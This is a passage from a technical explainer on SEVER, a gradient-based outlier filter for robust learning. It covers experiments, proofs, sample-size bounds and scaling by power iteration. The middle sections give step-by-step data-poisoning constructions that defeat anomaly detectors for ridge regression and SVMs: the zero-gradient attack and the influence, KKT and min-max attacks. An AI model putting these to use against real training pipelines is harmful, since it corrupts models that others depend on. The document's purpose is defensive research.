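An appendix to the paper describes a different algorithm, which filters at every step of gradient descent. It computes every example's gradient at the current parameters, uses a robust estimator to estimate the mean of the uncorrupted gradients, and moves the parameters against that estimate. Each step starts from the full dataset, including examples that earlier steps filtered out. Adarsh Prasad and colleagues independently published a similar method in 2018.

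The stepwise algorithm is easier to understand than SEVER because each step is an ordinary robust mean estimation problem. It also requires weaker assumptions about the data. SEVER's proof needs a single set of good examples whose gradients are well behaved at every possible setting of the parameters, while the stepwise algorithm allows the good set to differ from one setting to another.

But the stepwise filter is slow because it has to process every example at each step, whereas stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training large models, uses only a few. Over 10,000 steps on a million examples, the filter would compute 10 billion per-example gradients. Four rounds of SEVER would need at most four million, in addition to the four training runs. Most of the extra filtering would also achieve little, since Diakonikolas and colleagues found that if removed examples stay out, only a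 few runs of the filter remove anything. They also preferred SEVER because it can use fast existing software for each learning problem, while the stepwise method is tied to gradient descent.

### How they set up the tests

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER with two base learners. One was ridge regression, which is least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary. They trained the SVM with a commercial solver for quadratic programs rather than gradient descent. The outliers they added numbered between 0.5% and 10% of the clean data.

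They compared SEVER with six baselines:

- no defence at all
- removing examples whose inputs are far from the mean input
- removing examples with a large loss
- removing examples with a long gradient
- removing examples whose gradient is far from the mean gradient
- RANSAC, which fits many random subsets and keeps the best fit.

The four removal rules follow the same routine as SEVER, with a different score. The fifth baseline is the closest to SEVER, differing only in that it uses the full length of the centred gradient instead of its projection onto the top singular vector. The experimenters used the test error to pick RANSAC's best fit, which gave it some advantage.

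The comparison leaves out the minimum covariance determinant, a classical method that looks for the most compact subset of the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that it needs more than $2d$ examples and that their datasets are too small. That is true of their spam data, but their two regression datasets have more than seven examples per dimension, which is enough. They also object that the method is computationally intractable, and this applies to all the datasets.

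In every test, the researchers tuned the strength of the regularisation penalty on the uncorrupted data and then kept it fixed. Someone who had only a corrupted dataset could not do this. It probably makes all the error rates somewhat too low, though it does not obviously favour SEVER over the other methods.

### Outliers that force a regression to predict zero

For ridge regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues designed an attack that makes the model predict zero for every input. If $X$ is the matrix of clean inputs and $y$ the vector of clean targets, each of the $n_{\text{bad}}$ outliers has

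$$x_{\text{bad}} = \frac{X^\top y}{\alpha\, n_{\text{bad}}}, \qquad y_{\text{bad}} = -\beta.$$

We can check that this works by computing the gradients at $w = 0$. Each clean example has gradient $-y_i x_i$, so the clean gradients sum to $-X^\top y$. Each outlier has gradient $\beta x_{\text{bad}}$, so the outlier gradients sum to $\frac{\beta}{\alpha} X^\top y$. If $\alpha = \beta$, the two sums cancel. The penalty on large weights also has zero slope at $w = 0$, so training ends there.

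The adversary can still choose the size of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which lets it defeat the baselines. A larger $\alpha$ makes the inputs shorter, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the loss lower. The synthetic dataset had 5,000 training examples in 500 dimensions, with independent standard Gaussian inputs and targets that were a linear function of the inputs plus a little noise. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1 and the adversary adds 500 outliers with $\alpha = \beta = \frac12$. The scores at $w = 0$ are then approximately as follows.

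| What the filter measures | Average clean example | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 22 | 21 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Length of the gradient | 18 | 10.5 |
| Squared projection onto the outliers' shared direction | 3 | 110 |

By the first three measures, the outliers look more ordinary than many clean examples. But their gradients all point the same way, so the variance is largest in that direction. In the actual experiments, the attack tuned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately and added a little random noise to each outlier. In histograms of the scores at 10% corruption, the outliers were likewise mixed in with the clean examples for the baselines but far out in the tail for SEVER.

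### Results for regression

The real dataset came from drug discovery, and the task was to predict protein activity levels. It had 3,084 training examples in 410 dimensions and 1,000 test examples. Each filter ran for four rounds and removed a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ each time. At $\varepsilon = 10\%$ this adds up to almost a fifth of the data, about twice as many examples as there are outliers.

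The attack needed roughly 2% outliers to succeed on the synthetic data and 5% on the drug data. When Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned it to defeat the baselines, SEVER did substantially better than all of them from about 1.5% corruption on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. Most baselines did worse than no defence because they mainly removed clean examples. At 10% corruption, for example, a filter that removed as many examples as it was allowed, all of them clean, would raise the outliers' share of the data from 9.1% to 11.2%.

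With 10% corruption on the drug data, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 without corruption. SEVER thus removed only about a third of the excess error that the best baseline left. When the experimenters tuned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ against SEVER instead, its error remained fairly small.

The drug data also contained a few natural outliers. With little or no added corruption, every method had lower error than the ordinary model, apparently because each removed some of these outliers.

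### The attacks on support vector machines

The SVM tests used existing attacks, which Jacob Steinhardt, one of SEVER's authors, had developed with two other researchers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied defenders who remove anomalous examples before training. Their attacker knows the clean training data and the test data, and adds a small number of examples to raise the test error. The attacks got past five common detectors. These look for examples that

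- lie far from the centre of their class
- lie far out along the line between the two class centres
- have a large training loss
- have no close neighbours
- fall outside the main subspace of the data, which the detector finds by singular value decomposition.

The last of these sounds like SEVER but does almost the opposite. It assumes that normal data lie near the span of the top singular directions of the *inputs* and removes points far outside it, whereas SEVER looks for outliers along the top singular direction of the *gradients*.

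Ideally, the attacker would choose the poisoned examples that most harm the defender's final model while still passing the detectors. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another, because the attacker has to train a model on each candidate set of poisoned examples to evaluate it. Solving the problem exactly takes too much computation, so Koh and colleagues approximate it in three ways.

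The influence attack starts with some poisoned examples and improves them gradually. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how the test loss would change if an example moved slightly. After each move, the attack pushes the examples back into the region that the detectors accept.

In the KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, the attacker first picks a bad model and then looks for poisoned examples that would make training end at that model. For this to happen, the gradients of the poisoned examples must cancel those of the clean examples there. The ridge regression attack uses the same approach, with $w = 0$ as the bad model.

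In the min-max attack, the attacker tries to maximise training loss instead of test loss. The learner minimises this same loss, which makes the problem much easier to solve than the nested one. The attacker repeatedly adds an allowed example on which the current model has the highest loss, and the learner updates the model.

All three attacks place poisoned examples close together, so each one has neighbours and together they shift the detector's estimate of what normal data looks like. On a spam dataset built from emails of the company Enron, Koh and colleagues raised the test error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data.

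### Results for support vector machines

An SVM usually uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,(w\cdot x))$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The gradient is zero if the model classifies an example correctly with a margin of at least 1. Otherwise it is $-yx$, which is either the input or its negative. When poisoned examples are close together and have the same label, their nonzero gradients are therefore nearly identical. This may be why SEVER can detect attacks that evade so many other detectors.

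Diakonikolas and colleagues generated 56 sets of attacks on 500-dimensional synthetic data for each corruption rate from 0.5% to 3%. The test error without corruption was 5.8%. Under the attacks that worked best against the loss filter, SEVER's error stayed close to 5.8%, while the loss filter's exceeded 30% with 1.5% outliers. Under the attacks that worked best against SEVER, its error was at most 9.05%, still lower than the loss filter's error on the same attacks.

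The Enron dataset had 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails, in 5,116 dimensions. No single attack defeated all the baselines, but an adversary can choose the attack, so the worst case matters most. With 1% corruption, the worst error over all attacks was 7.34% for SEVER and between 13.43% and 20.48% for the baselines, compared with 3% on clean data.

These results are encouraging, but they don't confirm the theorem. As the first section explained, the number of examples that guarantees its conditions grows at least in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$. For the Enron data at 1% corruption, $d/\varepsilon$ is about 500,000, over a hundred times the number of emails, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good results SEVER got there.

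The attacks "against SEVER" were also weaker than they might have been. The experimenters tried many settings of existing attacks and reported the one that hurt SEVER most. They did not design an attack that was constrained to keep its SEVER score low, though Koh and colleagues defeated the other detectors with constraints of this kind. An attack designed for SEVER could well do more damage, especially to the simplified version with its fixed number of rounds.

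### Outliers with zero gradients

With 3% corruption on the Enron data, SEVER's worst error was 13.53%, much higher than at 1% but still lower than the baselines' worst errors. Diakonikolas and colleagues looked at 48 attacks at this rate (elsewhere they mention 96 attack settings for Enron, without explaining the difference). The error never exceeded 7% on 42 of them, but it was much higher on the other six.

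In those six attacks, the first round of SEVER gave some outliers extremely high scores and removed them. Other outliers had a gradient of zero, because the first group had moved the boundary so that the model classified them correctly. Retraining without the first group moved the boundary back, so the model misclassified some of the second group and their scores became large. The second round removed many of these, but retraining then exposed more outliers, and the tested version ran only two rounds.

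An outlier with zero gradient doesn't affect training, and it becomes harmful only if the model moves and its gradient stops being zero. The full algorithm partly protects against this by measuring the variance again after every retraining and stopping only if it finds nothing suspicious. A version that always stops after two rounds never checks the final model.

The remedy was to run three rounds instead of two, which brought the error on all six attacks down to at most 7.4%. The third round did not increase the total amount of data that SEVER was allowed to remove. In the SVM tests, the fraction removed from each class in each round was

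$$p = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{\min\{n_+, n_-\}}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{r},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The first factor is there because an attacker may put all the outliers in the smaller class. If that class makes up a quarter of the data, for instance, outliers amounting to 3% of the whole dataset amount to 12% of the class. Two rounds would then remove 6% each, and three rounds 4% each. So the improvement came from retraining more often between removals.

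This makes the number of rounds an important choice, and the experimenters found the right one here by examining attacks whose outliers they had planted themselves. A user wouldn't know which examples were bad, and couldn't tell from the training data alone that two rounds were too few. The experimenters also gave no three-round results for the baselines. Since they note that *any* method needs three rounds to do reasonably well against some of these attacks, the baselines might have improved too.

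### What about neural networks?

Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper, in March 2018, that SEVER "handles non-convex models such as neural networks", and they repeated this in the 2019 version. The claim has some basis, since the algorithm needs only gradients and a base learner, and the theorem covers non-convex losses. For those losses, though, the theorem guarantees only an approximate critical point.

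None of the experiments used a neural network. Ridge regression and the SVM are linear models with convex losses, so a solver can find the best parameters. They have about one parameter per input feature, so even the Enron gradient matrix has only about 21 million entries. The retraining that exposed the hidden outliers also relied on the model being too simple to fit them. When an SVM's boundary moves back, it has to misclassify those emails, whereas a large network may still fit them, leaving their gradients near zero.

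For future work, Diakonikolas and colleagues propose a more modest role for neural networks, in which they learn the features for a simple model that SEVER protects. SEVER performs best when the input features have small covariance and predict the target well, for example when many roughly independent features each carry some of the signal. A network could learn such features, preferably from a separate dataset known to be free of outliers. This would keep SEVER in the setting where they had tested it, but it would not protect the network's own training.

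## What does SEVER guarantee, and why does the proof go through?

SEVER's theorem bounds the slope of the clean population loss at the parameters SEVER returns. If the clean data are well behaved, that slope is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, whatever the adversary does. What this implies about the model's quality depends on the shape of the loss.

### The theorem

Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of permitted parameter settings, and suppose that an adversary has replaced up to $\varepsilon n$ of the $n$ examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that there is a set $G$ of at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ good examples, and a number $\sigma$, for which two conditions hold at *every* $w$ in $\mathcal H$:

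1. The gradients of the good examples have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction: $\mathrm{Cov}_{i\in G}[\nabla f_i(w)] \preceq \sigma^2 I$.
2. The average gradient of the good examples is close to the gradient of the clean population loss: $\big\|\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\nabla f_i(w) - \nabla \bar f(w)\big\| \le \sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$.

Suppose also that the base learner always returns a $\gamma$-approximate critical point of the average loss on the examples it receives, meaning that no small permitted step lowers that loss at a rate faster than $\gamma$. Then, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns a $(\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon))$-approximate critical point of the clean population loss $\bar f$. If this point is not on the boundary of $\mathcal H$, the gradient of $\bar f$ there has length at most $\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon)$.

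Neither condition mentions the bad examples, so they can be anything. The probability of 9/10 refers only to the random thresholds in the filter.

### Why the conditions must hold at every parameter setting

The base learner chooses $w$ after seeing the data, and the adversary can influence that choice. We cannot know the final $w$ in advance, so good behaviour at one fixed $w$ is not enough.

For the ten flats in the first section, the clean per-example gradients have variance $11 + 74.8\,(w-2)^2$. Their standard deviation is 3.3 at the best slope, $w = 2$, but 17.6 at $w = 0$. If $\mathcal H$ is the range from 0 to 4, $\sigma$ must be at least 17.6 to cover the whole range, and the error bound grows with $\sigma$. If the range were unlimited, no finite $\sigma$ would be large enough. The full version of the theorem therefore lets $\sigma$ grow with the distance from the best parameters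 $w^*$, as $\sigma_0 + \sigma_1\|w - w^*\|$.

The same set $G$ must also work for every $w$. SEVER never puts back an example it has removed, and the proof relies on a count of how many members of $G$ have been removed. If different examples were good at different parameter settings, one round could remove examples that a later round needs, and the count would no longer support the proof.

### On average, the filter removes at least as many bad examples as good ones

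As with the 2017 filter, the expected number of examples SEVER removes from any group is proportional to the group's total score. To prove that SEVER removes at least as many bad examples as good ones on average, it is enough to show that the bad examples account for at least half of the total score.

The filter acts only if the mean score exceeds $12\sigma^2$. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the mean of the remaining good gradients and the mean of all remaining gradients, measured along the top singular vector. If at least two thirds of the data remain, the good gradients have variance at most $2\sigma^2$ along this direction, so their mean score is at most $2\sigma^2 + \Delta^2$.

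If $\Delta^2 \le 4\sigma^2$, the mean score of the good examples is at most $6\sigma^2$. This is less than half the overall mean, so the good examples account for less than half of the total score.

If $\Delta^2 > 4\sigma^2$, the bad examples again account for more than half of the total score. The bad gradients balance the good ones around the overall mean, so with $m$ good examples for every bad one, the mean of the bad gradients lies $m\Delta$ away on the other side, and their mean score is at least $m^2\Delta^2$. The $m$ good examples together score at most $m(2\sigma^2 + \Delta^2)$, which is less than $1.5\,m\Delta^2$ and therefore less than $m^2\Delta^2$, since $m$ is at least 2. In the previous section's example with 100 values, the two bad ones accounted for 4,802 of the total score of 4,998.

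### The filter is unlikely to remove much more than it should

An average over many runs doesn't rule out a disastrous single run. To control this risk, Diakonikolas and colleagues track the number of bad examples still in the data plus the number of good examples already removed. This total starts at no more than $\varepsilon n$. Removing a bad example lowers it by one, and removing a good example raises it by one. Each round removes, on average, at least as many bad examples as good ones, so the expected change in the total is zero or negative.

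Such a sequence is a supermartingale. It behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game, who has at most a one in ten chance of ever having ten times the starting amount. So with probability at least 9/10, the number never exceeds $10\varepsilon n$, and SEVER removes at most $10\varepsilon n$ good examples and $\varepsilon n$ bad ones, or $11\varepsilon n$ in total.

The argument about scores works only while at least two thirds of the data remain, so the proof requires $11\varepsilon \le 1/3$, or $\varepsilon \le 1/33$, about 3%. The theorem as stated has no such limit. A more careful analysis could probably raise the limit somewhat, but the regression experiments used up to 10% outliers, well outside what this proof covers.

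### Two sets that share most of their points have close means

When SEVER stops, the variance of the remaining gradients is at most $12\sigma^2$ along the top singular vector, and therefore in every direction. The remaining set and $G$ share most of their examples. The last step is to show that the two sets' average gradients are close.

Removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the points from a set with variance $V$ in some direction moves the mean in that direction by at most

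$$\sqrt{\frac{V\alpha}{1-\alpha}},$$

by the same argument as for mean estimation. We can apply this twice. Going from $G$ to the shared examples drops at most $11\varepsilon n$ good ones, which moves the mean by about $\sigma\sqrt{11\varepsilon}$. Going from the remaining set to the shared examples drops at most $\varepsilon n$ bad ones, which moves it by about $\sqrt{12}\,\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. Condition 2 adds another $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ to get from $G$ to the clean population. The total is

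$$(\sqrt{11} + \sqrt{12} + 1)\,\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon \approx 7.8\,\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon .$$

The base learner has already brought the average gradient of the remaining set to within $\gamma$ of zero, so the clean gradient is at most $\gamma + 7.8\,\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. The paper doesn't work out the constant. At 1% corruption, the exact calculation gives $0.82\,\sigma$, about eight times the $0.1\,\sigma$ obtained by ignoring constants. The number of parameters $d$ does not appear, because every comparison takes place along a single direction and the variance along the top singular vector bounds the variance in all other directions. The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ cannot be improved under these assumptions, as is already known from mean estimation.

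The last part of the proof uses only the number of examples that SEVER removed, so a user who knows $\varepsilon$ can check whether a run is safe by counting them. If SEVER removed more than $11\varepsilon n$ examples, the user can start again with new random thresholds. As long as the two conditions hold, the chance that three independent runs all remove too many is at most 1 in 1,000.

### When a flat point is a good model

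The proof does not require the loss to be convex, but a small gradient is a good indicator of the model's quality only when the loss is convex.

A convex loss never curves downwards. Suppose its slope at $w$, in the direction of the best parameters $w^*$, is at least $-\delta$. The slope can only increase along the way, so moving to $w^*$ lowers the loss by at most $\delta$ times the distance. If all permitted parameters have length at most $r$, the loss of SEVER's output exceeds the lowest possible loss by

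$$\bar f(w) - \bar f(w^*) = O\big((\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon + \gamma)\,r\big).$$

If the loss is $\xi$-strongly convex, its slope rises by at least $\xi$ per unit of distance. A point with a small slope is therefore within order $\delta/\xi$ of $w^*$, and the excess loss is $O\big((\varepsilon\sigma^2 + \gamma^2)/\xi\big)$. With $\sigma = \xi = 1$, $\gamma = 0$, $r = 10$ and 1% corruption, the bound is 1 without strong convexity and 0.01 with it, ignoring constants.

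Strong convexity also helps when the gradients spread out more as the parameters move away from $w^*$, as they do for the flats. The first run of SEVER finds parameters somewhat close to $w^*$. A second run can then search a smaller ball around them, where $\sigma$ is smaller, so its answer is more accurate and the next ball can be smaller still. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that repeating this removes the effect of $\sigma_1$ after a number of runs that grows only with the logarithm of the initial radius. The ball keeps shrinking only if the curvature $\xi$ is at least a constant times $\sigma_1\sqrt\varepsilon$.

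For non-convex losses, an approximate critical point can be a very bad model. Suppose we predict the price of a flat as $w_1 w_2 x$, with two weights instead of one, which is about the simplest two-layer neural network. At $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, the gradient of every example, clean or bad, is zero. The variance is therefore zero too, so SEVER stops without removing anything. The theorem holds, because this is a critical point of the clean loss, but the model predicts a price of zero for every flat. Gradient descent would probably not end there from a random start, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

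### Rates for regression and classification

For linear regression with noise of variance 1, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a SEVER-based algorithm finds parameters within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $w^*$. The inputs must have bounded fourth moments, so that very large ones are rare. They must also vary by some minimum amount in every direction, because no method could learn the weight on a feature that never changes. The full statement of the result includes this second condition, but the short version in the main text omits it.

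The proof uses on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ examples because it relies on estimating, for every flat boundary through the space, the fraction of inputs on one side to within $\varepsilon/d^2$. The standard inequality for this requires on the order of $d$ divided by the square of that accuracy. For the drug data at 10% corruption, this is about $10^{15}$ examples, while the training set had 3,084. The number actually required is almost certainly much smaller than this bound.

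Linear classifiers need far fewer examples, on the order of $d\log(d/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. For both the hinge loss and the logistic loss, the gradient is the input multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. So if the inputs have a bounded second moment in every direction, the gradients do too, and condition 1 holds at every $w$. Diakonikolas and colleagues also replace condition 2 with a weaker one, which requires the average *losses* to agree at every $w$ but the average gradients to agree only at $w^*$.

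The excess loss is larger, however, of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor for the logistic loss. The best weight vector may be very long, and the convex bound grows as $r\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $r$ is the permitted length. Limiting the length also increases the loss, mainly for examples within about $1/r$ of the boundary between the classes, and the theorem assumes that at most a fraction of order $1/r$ of the inputs lie that close. Setting $r = \varepsilon^{-1/4}$ balances the two errors.

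At 1% corruption, $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is 0.32. A model with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1, so the guarantee is rather weak. On the Enron emails, SEVER did much better than it guarantees.

### How many examples the conditions need

The theorem takes its two conditions as given. A separate result, Proposition B.5, gives a number of examples that makes them hold with high probability. Let $r$ now be the diameter of $\mathcal H$. Suppose that no clean per-example gradient ever differs from the population gradient by more than $L$, and that this difference changes by at most $\beta$ when $w$ moves by one unit. Then it is enough to have

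$$n \ge C\,\frac{d L^2}{\sigma^2\varepsilon}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{r\beta L}{\sigma^2\varepsilon}\Big)$$

for some constant $C$.

The factor $d$ arises because the conditions must hold for infinitely many parameter settings and directions. For one setting and one direction, the conditions concern averages of $n$ independent numbers, and they fail with probability at most about $e^{-c\,n\sigma^2\varepsilon/L^2}$ for some constant $c$. To cover all settings and directions, the proof lays a fine grid over both and uses the limit $\beta$ to extend the conditions from each grid point to its surroundings.

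A grid with ten points along each axis has $10^d$ points, so the number of cases is exponential in $d$. By the union bound, the chance that any case fails is at most the number of cases times the chance that a single case fails. To keep this bound small, $n\sigma^2\varepsilon/L^2$ must exceed the logarithm of the number of cases, which is $d$ times a logarithmic factor.

The version of the proposition in the main text leaves out $L$, which may depend on $d$. If the gradients have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ directions, their average squared distance from the mean is $d\sigma^2$, so $L^2$ is at least $d\sigma^2$. The required number of examples is then of order $d^2/\varepsilon$ instead of $d/\varepsilon$.

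Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, argue that the proof of Proposition B.5 misapplies a concentration inequality and that the required number of samples has an extra term of order $dL^4/\sigma^4$. When $L^2 = d\sigma^2$, this term is of order $d^3$. Their correction may be unnecessary, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only that the squared deviations lie between 0 and $L^2$. A multiplicative Chernoff bound also uses that they average at most $\sigma^2$, and it seems to give the original number. The dispute doesn't affect the main theorem, which assumes the conditions directly.

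### Filtering at every step can need fewer examples

Diakonikolas and colleagues give robust gradient descent, the stepwise method from the previous section, the same guarantee as SEVER, an $O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon)$-approximate critical point. The reason is simple. If the slope of $\bar f$ changes by at most $\bar\beta$ per unit of distance and the estimate of the clean gradient is off by a vector $e$, a step of size $1/\bar\beta$ gives

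$$\bar f(w_{\text{new}}) \le \bar f(w) - \frac{1}{2\bar\beta}\big(\|\nabla\bar f(w)\|^2 - \|e\|^2\big).$$

The loss keeps falling as long as the true gradient is longer than the error in its estimate, and the filter keeps that error to order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$.

Diakonikolas and colleagues didn't work out how many examples this method needs under its weaker assumption, which allows a different good set at each parameter setting. Gao and colleagues say that the similar method of Prasad and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Jambulapati and colleagues on faster algorithms both focus on regression.

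Gao and colleagues supply the missing analysis for convex losses. If $\mathcal H$ has diameter $D$, the excess loss is at most of order

$$D\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon + D\sigma\sqrt{d/n},$$

up to logarithmic factors in the second term. The first term comes from the corruption, and the second is sampling error that would be there even with clean data. With about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, the second term is no larger than the first. Here $L$ enters only through logarithms. This seems to be because each parameter setting has its own good set. If a few clean examples have extreme gradients at some $w$, the proof can treat them as bad there and as good elsewhere.

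They also prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from the logarithmic factors. The corruption part of this proof reuses the rare value $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the lower bound for mean estimation. With the loss $-wx$, if the rare values are genuine, the best $w$ is at the edge of the permitted range, so getting the mean of $x$ wrong can increase the expected loss by up to $D\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$.

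A second algorithm in the same paper reaches this rate under weaker assumptions. At each step it rounds $w$ to the nearest point of a fine grid and estimates the gradient there. The proof then needs good sets only at grid points, so the individual losses can have kinks as long as their average $\bar f$ is smooth. For example, half the losses could be $h + g$ and half $h - g$, where $h$ is smooth and $g$ is not, because $g$ cancels in the average. The grid has exponentially many points, but the algorithm can find the nearest one without listing them by rounding each coordinate.

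These substantially improve the theory, but they don't make robust gradient descent faster in practice, and the bounds on excess loss apply only to convex problems.

### Ruling out saddle points

One way to strengthen the guarantee for non-convex losses is to consider curvature as well as slope. In the example with two weights, the gradient is zero when both weights are zero, but raising both together lowers the loss. This point is a saddle, where the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has a negative eigenvalue.

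*Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm that avoids such saddles under ε-corruption with a dimension-free error. It finds parameters where the clean gradient has length at most $O(\sigma_g\sqrt\varepsilon)$ and no eigenvalue of the clean Hessian is below $-O(\sigma_H\sqrt\varepsilon)$. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_H$ bound the spread of the per-example gradients and Hessians. This guarantee rules out the bad solution for the flats if $\sigma_H\sqrt\varepsilon$ is small enough. The proof assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region throughout training.

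The algorithm estimates the Hessian with the same robust method it uses for the gradient, treating each example's Hessian as a vector with $d^2$ entries. Robust mean estimation needs a number of examples proportional to the number of entries, so the requirement rises to about $d^2/\varepsilon$.

Estimating only gradients and adding small random perturbations to escape from saddles would be much less demanding, and it works on clean data. Yin and colleagues tried this in 2019, using a number of examples that grows only linearly in $d$. But Li and colleagues point out that the resulting bound on the negative curvature is of order $(\varepsilon d)^{1/5}$. With a million parameters and 1% corruption, $(\varepsilon d)^{1/5}$ is about 6, whereas $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

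Li and colleagues also give evidence that efficient algorithms can't avoid the factor $d^2$. They study matrix sensing, the problem of recovering an unknown low-rank matrix from random linear measurements. A $d \times d$ matrix of rank one has about $d$ free parameters, and an exponential-time algorithm can recover it from about $d/\varepsilon$ measurements. Statistical-query algorithms that use substantially fewer than $d^2$ measurements would need exponentially many queries. The evidence is limited to statistical-query algorithms, though they are a broad class.

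On matrix sensing, their own algorithm recovers the matrix exactly despite the corrupt data, provided the clean measurements contain no noise. The spread of the clean gradients shrinks to zero as the parameters approach the right answer, and the estimation error shrinks with it, much as it does when SEVER runs repeatedly on smaller and smaller balls. But the guarantee only allows a corrupt fraction of order $1/(\kappa^3 r^3)$, where $r$ is the rank and $\kappa \geq 36$ measures how unevenly sized the matrix's components may be. Even for rank one, ignoring constants, this is at most about 1 example in 47,000.

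### The numbers for a million parameters

The table applies these results to a model with a million parameters and 1% corruption, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first row assumes that the gradients vary equally in all directions.

| Result | Type of loss | What it bounds | Examples needed | For $d = 10^6$, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVER, general theorem | convex or not | slope | $d^2/\varepsilon$ | $10^{14}$ |
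| SEVER, linear classification | hinge or logistic | excess loss | $d/\varepsilon$ | $10^8$ |
| SEVER, linear regression | squared | distance from $w^*$ | $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{34}$ |
| Gao and colleagues | convex | excess loss | $d/\varepsilon$ | $10^8$ |
| Li and colleagues | convex or not | slope and curvature | $d^2/\varepsilon$ | $10^{14}$ |

Most of these numbers are only known to be sufficient, so better proofs could lower them. For general convex losses, however, the lower bound of Gao and colleagues leaves little room for improvement. In the worst case, sampling error of order $D\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ exceeds the error from corruption until there are about $1/\varepsilon$ examples per parameter, or a hundred at 1% corruption.

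## Are memory and computing time what keeps SEVER from deep networks?

Deep learning researchers usually avoid SEVER because its gradient matrix is too big to store, although the sample sizes in the last table would already rule out a guarantee for most networks. In their paper on corrupted supervision, Liu and colleagues write that SEVER needs a computationally demanding singular value decomposition of the $n \times d$ gradient matrix. In their experiments $n$ is 60,000 and $d$ is in the millions, so storing the matrix would take as much GPU memory as 60,000 copies of the network. They conclude that SEVER cannot be applied to deep networks even with the best hardware.

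The arithmetic is right. With one million parameters and four bytes per number, the matrix takes

$$60{,}000 \times 10^6 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 240 \text{ GB},$$

which was several times the memory of most GPUs in 2021. For a language model with 100 billion parameters, a single gradient takes 400 GB, and 60,000 of them take 24 petabytes.

SEVER's inventors have described its scalability in different ways. In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues called the method highly scalable because, apart from running the base learner, it only has to find one singular vector. Two of the inventors, Diakonikolas and Kane, later worked with colleagues on low-memory algorithms. Their 2022 paper, *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, cites SEVER as a case where storage significantly hindered scalability.

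Sometimes even the full gradient matrix is small enough to store. For their regression tests, Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 512 inputs and 256 hidden units per layer on about 16,000 examples. Such a network has about 200,000 parameters, so its gradient matrix takes about 13 GB and would have fitted on many GPUs of the time. They did not include SEVER as a baseline in that experiment, although they could have.

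### Finding the top direction without the matrix

Power iteration can find the top singular vector $v$ of the gradient matrix $G$ without a full decomposition. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $G$ and then by $G^\top$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each iteration stretches every component of the vector in proportion to the variance in that direction, so the vector converges to $v$, the direction with the largest variance.

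For a neural network, both multiplications are possible without ever storing $G$.

1. **Multiplying by $G$.** Entry $i$ of $u = Gv$ is the slope of example $i$'s loss as the parameters move along $v$, minus the average of these slopes:
$$u_i = \nabla f_i(w)\cdot v - \hat\nabla\cdot v.$$
Software can compute the slopes for a whole batch of examples in one pass from the network's input to its output, a technique called forward-mode differentiation.
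2. **Multiplying by $G^\top$.** The entries of $u$ sum to zero, so the average gradient drops out and
$$G^\top u = \sum_i u_i \nabla f_i(w).$$
This is the gradient of a weighted training loss, $\sum_i u_i f_i(w)$ with the weights $u_i$ held fixed. An ordinary backward pass computes it.

After the last iteration, one more multiplication by $G$ gives the $u_i$ for the final $v$, and their squares are the outlier scores. The only extra things to store are $v$, a running sum for the next $v$, and one number per example. For 60,000 examples and a million parameters, this takes about 8 MB instead of 240 GB.

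In the streaming paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues already note that multiplying a covariance matrix by a vector takes time of order $nd$ without forming the matrix, and that about $\log d$ such products are enough to estimate the largest variance. They assume the algorithm can read the data points again on each pass. With a network, it would have to recompute the gradients instead, which saves memory but takes time.

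### How many passes does this take?

If an attack stands out clearly, very few iterations are enough. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, the variance is about 197 in the direction of the attack and about 1 in every other direction. A random starting vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.01 in the direction of the attack. Two iterations multiply that component by $197^2$, to about 390, while the rest of the vector keeps a length of about 1, so the result points almost exactly in the direction of the attack.

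Power iteration is slower when many directions have similar variances, but then it doesn't have to find the exact top vector. SEVER's proof that the filter removes at least as many bad examples as good ones, on average, works in *any* direction where the mean score exceeds $12\sigma^2$. Suppose we can only be confident of finding a direction with at least half the largest variance. If the mean score there is below $12\sigma^2$, the variance in every direction is below $24\sigma^2$, and the constant in the error bound rises from 7.8 to

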